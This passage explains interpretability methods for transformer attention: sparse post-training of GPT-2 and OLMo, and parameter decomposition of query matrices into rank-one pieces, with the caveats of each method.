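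Another approach is to change the model so that its functions are easier to separate. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains GPT-2 and OLMo further to make their attention sparse. Afterwards, substantially fewer heads explain 90 per cent of each model's behaviour on a copying task, and most attention to the first token disappears from GPT-2's later layers. So the number of heads that take part in a function can depend on training. However, the sparse model's circuits need not match those of the original.

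Parameter decomposition instead splits each original weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces, such as rank-one matrices. It looks for a sum in which most pieces can be removed on any given input without affecting the output. A rank-one piece of W_Q has the form p w^T, where w is a direction in the stream and p is a vector in the head's query space. A free transform changes p to Mp but leaves w and the effect of removing the piece unchanged. If the analyst stacks the query matrices of all heads before splitting them, one piece can span several heads.

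This approach does not rely on the arbitrary coordinates inside a head, as long as the training penalties do not depend on them either. It still assumes that only a few pieces matter on each input, so its results need the same controls. If a piece spans several heads, removing it changes the scores in each of them, and each head applies its own softmax to those scores.
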